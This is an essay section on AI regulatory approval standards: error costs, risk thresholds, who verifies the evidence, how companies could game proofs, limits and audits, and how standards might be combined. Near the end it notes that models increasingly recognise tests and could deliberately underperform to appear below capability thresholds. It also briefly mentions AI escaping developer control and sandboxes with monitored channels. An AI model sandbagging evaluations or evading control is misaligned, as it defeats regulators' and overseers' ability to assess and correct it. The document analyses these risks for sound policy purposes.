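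### Approving a dangerous system or refusing a safe one

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous system or by refusing a safe one. Suppose 100 systems apply for approval, of which 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous, and the regulator has one imperfect test. With a low pass mark, it approves 85 of the safe systems and 3 of the dangerous ones. With a high pass mark, it approves 45 safe systems and 1 dangerous one. Each safe system brings benefits worth $1 billion, and each dangerous one brings no benefits and does harm worth H billion dollars. The net benefit, in billions of dollars, is then:

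- low pass mark: 85 − 3H
- high pass mark: 45 − H
- refusing every system: 0

| Harm from each dangerous system | Low pass mark | High pass mark | Refuse all | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | +$70 billion | +$40 billion | 0 | Low pass mark |
| $30 billion | −$5 billion | +$15 billion | 0 | High pass mark |
| $100 billion | −$215 billion | −$55 billion | 0 | Refuse all |

The high pass mark is better than the low one when H exceeds $20 billion. Above $45 billion, refusing every system is best, even though nine in ten are safe. A more accurate test could justify approving some systems even then. If a dangerous system would do $10 trillion of harm, approving 45 safe systems would be worthwhile only if the test missed fewer than about 1 in 2,200 dangerous ones. The test in the example misses 1 in 10 at the high pass mark.

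Refusal has a value of zero in the formula only if the refused systems then do no harm. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that never reaches the market endangers few people, whereas thieves can steal an AI model or another laboratory can develop a similar one. They also warn against choosing the strictest response merely because somebody can imagine the end of the world. A large enough H always makes the formula favour refusal, so supporters of a strict rule also need evidence about how many applicants are dangerous and how people would respond to a disaster.

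Ball and Tegmark disagree less about these errors than their estimates suggest. Tegmark accepts that learning from accidents worked well for cars and fire, and would keep that approach for most AI tools. Ball accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the company owns, and that such risks are a classic reason for other public policy. He would rather intervene where an attack needs physical materials, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This would help against engineered viruses, but it would not stop a cyberattack or keep an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

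### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

California's law and the EU's Code leave companies to set their own thresholds. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and calls for democratically accountable standards. A week later, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), twenty organisations, including FLI, asked the US Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. The letter does not propose a level of risk that the standards should allow.

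Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that the decision should ideally belong to regulators, because most of the people at risk are outside the company. But existing regulators disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, their yearly probability limits range from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits. Borrowing is less suitable for AI, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Shipping regulators estimated benefits partly from company revenues, but revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

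Regulators may also be stricter about large disasters than a simple cost-benefit calculation would require. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, and divides that limit by 100 each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. The limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths is therefore 1 in a billion. If a regulator extended this rule to an AI catastrophe with a million deaths, the limit would be 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. No developer could show that its system met this limit, so a numerical limit, like a proof requirement, can in effect be a moratorium.

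Ball worried that the list of harms would grow. He said a panel that had to decide only whether a model would take over the world might approve nearly everything, but one that included trade unions and other interests might block a useful model because it would eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and said he would be happy to start with one requirement, that companies make "a good quantitative case" that a model will not overthrow the US government. A short list like this would limit the regulator's power, but the probability of such an overthrow is especially hard to estimate.

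Opponents of approval also have reason to want a published pass mark. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed", but it also complains that current federal practice gives the industry no clear public standard for what makes a model safe or dangerous.

### Who can check the evidence?

A regulator would need hardly any staff to check a formal proof, but checking the specification takes people who know the subject. For the electricity agent, network engineers would have to work out when each approved command could cause a blackout. For a general model, the regulator might need specialists in every field where people use it.

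A numerical estimate requires statisticians and information that no single organisation has. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences. A company estimating the risk of a terrorist attack therefore has to guess at the information governments hold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to make their own estimates, partly because companies will want low ones.

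Safety cases need the most expert labour. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and collected hundreds of indicators from each bank every quarter. No similar system existed for AI developers. An AI regulator might need far fewer people, since only a handful of companies train the largest models, but it would have to compete with those companies for staff who understand the models.

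Experienced regulators also struggle to follow up after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 31% of those promises. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of further testing could have the same difficulty, and the developer might have replaced the model long before the results arrived.

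A moratorium would also need inspectors, but Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that the US government lacks the people and technology to verify one across the country and would have to rely on companies' own reports. The largest training runs may be easier to find, because they need huge data centres whose owners can see how much computation a customer uses. Carpenter and Ezell think supervision may work best in an industry with few companies. But Ball fears that kind of concentration, and a policy that kept the industry small enough to inspect could also increase the power of the companies in it.

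### How a company could game each standard

The easiest way to cheat on a proof requirement is to prove something trivial. If the electricity company put every possible command on its approved list, it could correctly prove that the agent sends only approved commands, but the proof would protect nobody. A regulator can prevent this by writing the specification itself or by asking an independent expert for examples of harmful behaviour that the specification should exclude.

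A company can make a numerical limit easier to meet by choosing a convenient risk model. Suppose the law allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster for each category of harm. A company that divides biological attacks into three categories triples its allowance for them. A single limit on the combined risk avoids this. The US space industry, for example, replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total.

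Companies can also exploit the choice of baseline. A company may argue that attackers can already get similar help from a rival's model, so its own adds almost nothing to the risk. If every company argues this way, each can pass while together they raise the risk a great deal. Koessler and colleagues therefore want regulators to define the baseline. They also suggest having a different assessor judge each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily adjust the answers to produce a desired total.

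Under a demonstration standard, a company can run several tests and submit only the best result. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing an audit by luck, and the company commissions five independent audits, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This is harder for drug companies because they must register a new drug with the FDA before they test it on people, and outside scientists usually help design the trials. An AI regulator could require developers to register each test in advance and report every result.

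A company could also change its model after passing. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can alter what a model does, and so can new software around it. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that knows everything about the original model but never sees the modified one. The law would need to define which changes require a new application. Companies might delay security fixes if every change required one, but if few did, the product in use could soon differ from the one approved.

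### Combining the standards

Since each standard has different weaknesses, several proposals use more than one. FLI's tiers require stricter evidence as the danger increases, which is sensible in principle. But strict evidence is hardest to obtain for systems in the highest tiers, so the scheme regulates the lower tiers and, for now, bans the top one. It also gives companies a reason to keep their systems just below each boundary.

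An AI developer could also include proofs of narrow components in a safety case, as the electricity company did with its filter. For example, it might prove that a sandbox blocks all network traffic except through one monitored channel, then use tests and expert judgement to argue that the monitor is good enough. The proof would remove one source of doubt and let reviewers focus on the rest. Developers could start on this now, because the component can be small even if the model is very large.

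Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger further safeguards. A regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which abilities would raise the risk above that level. Companies would test their models for those abilities, without having to estimate the probability of catastrophe for every release.

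Righetti's model of engineered epidemics can illustrate the method. In that model, an AI that enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza raised the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.0%. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 0.5%, and the risk rises in proportion to the share of graduates. The regulator would then require safeguards once an AI could help about 4% of graduates. But 1.0% was the central estimate in a range that reached 13%. A regulator that used the upper figure would set the threshold at about 0.3% of graduates, roughly fifteen times stricter. The method gives companies a threshold they can test against, but the choice of threshold still depends on an uncertain estimate of risk.

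For this reason, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them until estimates become more reliable. A company that exceeded one might have to notify the regulator or commission more tests. They also describe a compromise from other industries that uses two limits. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In the usual version of this approach, an operator whose risk falls between the two must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a regulator used two limits for AI, a small change in a doubtful estimate would not have to turn an approval into a ban.

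Policy since 2024 has followed this advice more closely on capabilities than on risk. The EU's Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they judge whether a model is acceptable using tiers that are defined by capability and need not include those estimates. Lehane asks Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" regulation but does not name an acceptable level of risk. Without one, a capability threshold may be easy to apply but set too high or too low.

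The case for relying on capability tests has also weakened in one respect. Koessler and colleagues preferred them because test results were much less uncertain than risk estimates. Since then, models have become better at recognising tests, and a model that deliberately did badly could appear to be below a threshold it had already crossed. A regulator that uses capability thresholds therefore needs evidence that the tests bring out a model's full abilities.

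A proof requirement could also wait until developers can meet it. *Affirmative safety* suggests that if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with mathematical guarantees, governments might need to require that method above a certain level of capability. A legislature could write this into law now as a conditional duty and rely on safety cases in the meantime. The law would have to name the body that decides when the method is ready and say how much extra cost or lost performance developers must accept. Otherwise, companies that had invested heavily in neural networks would have a strong incentive to argue that the method was not ready.
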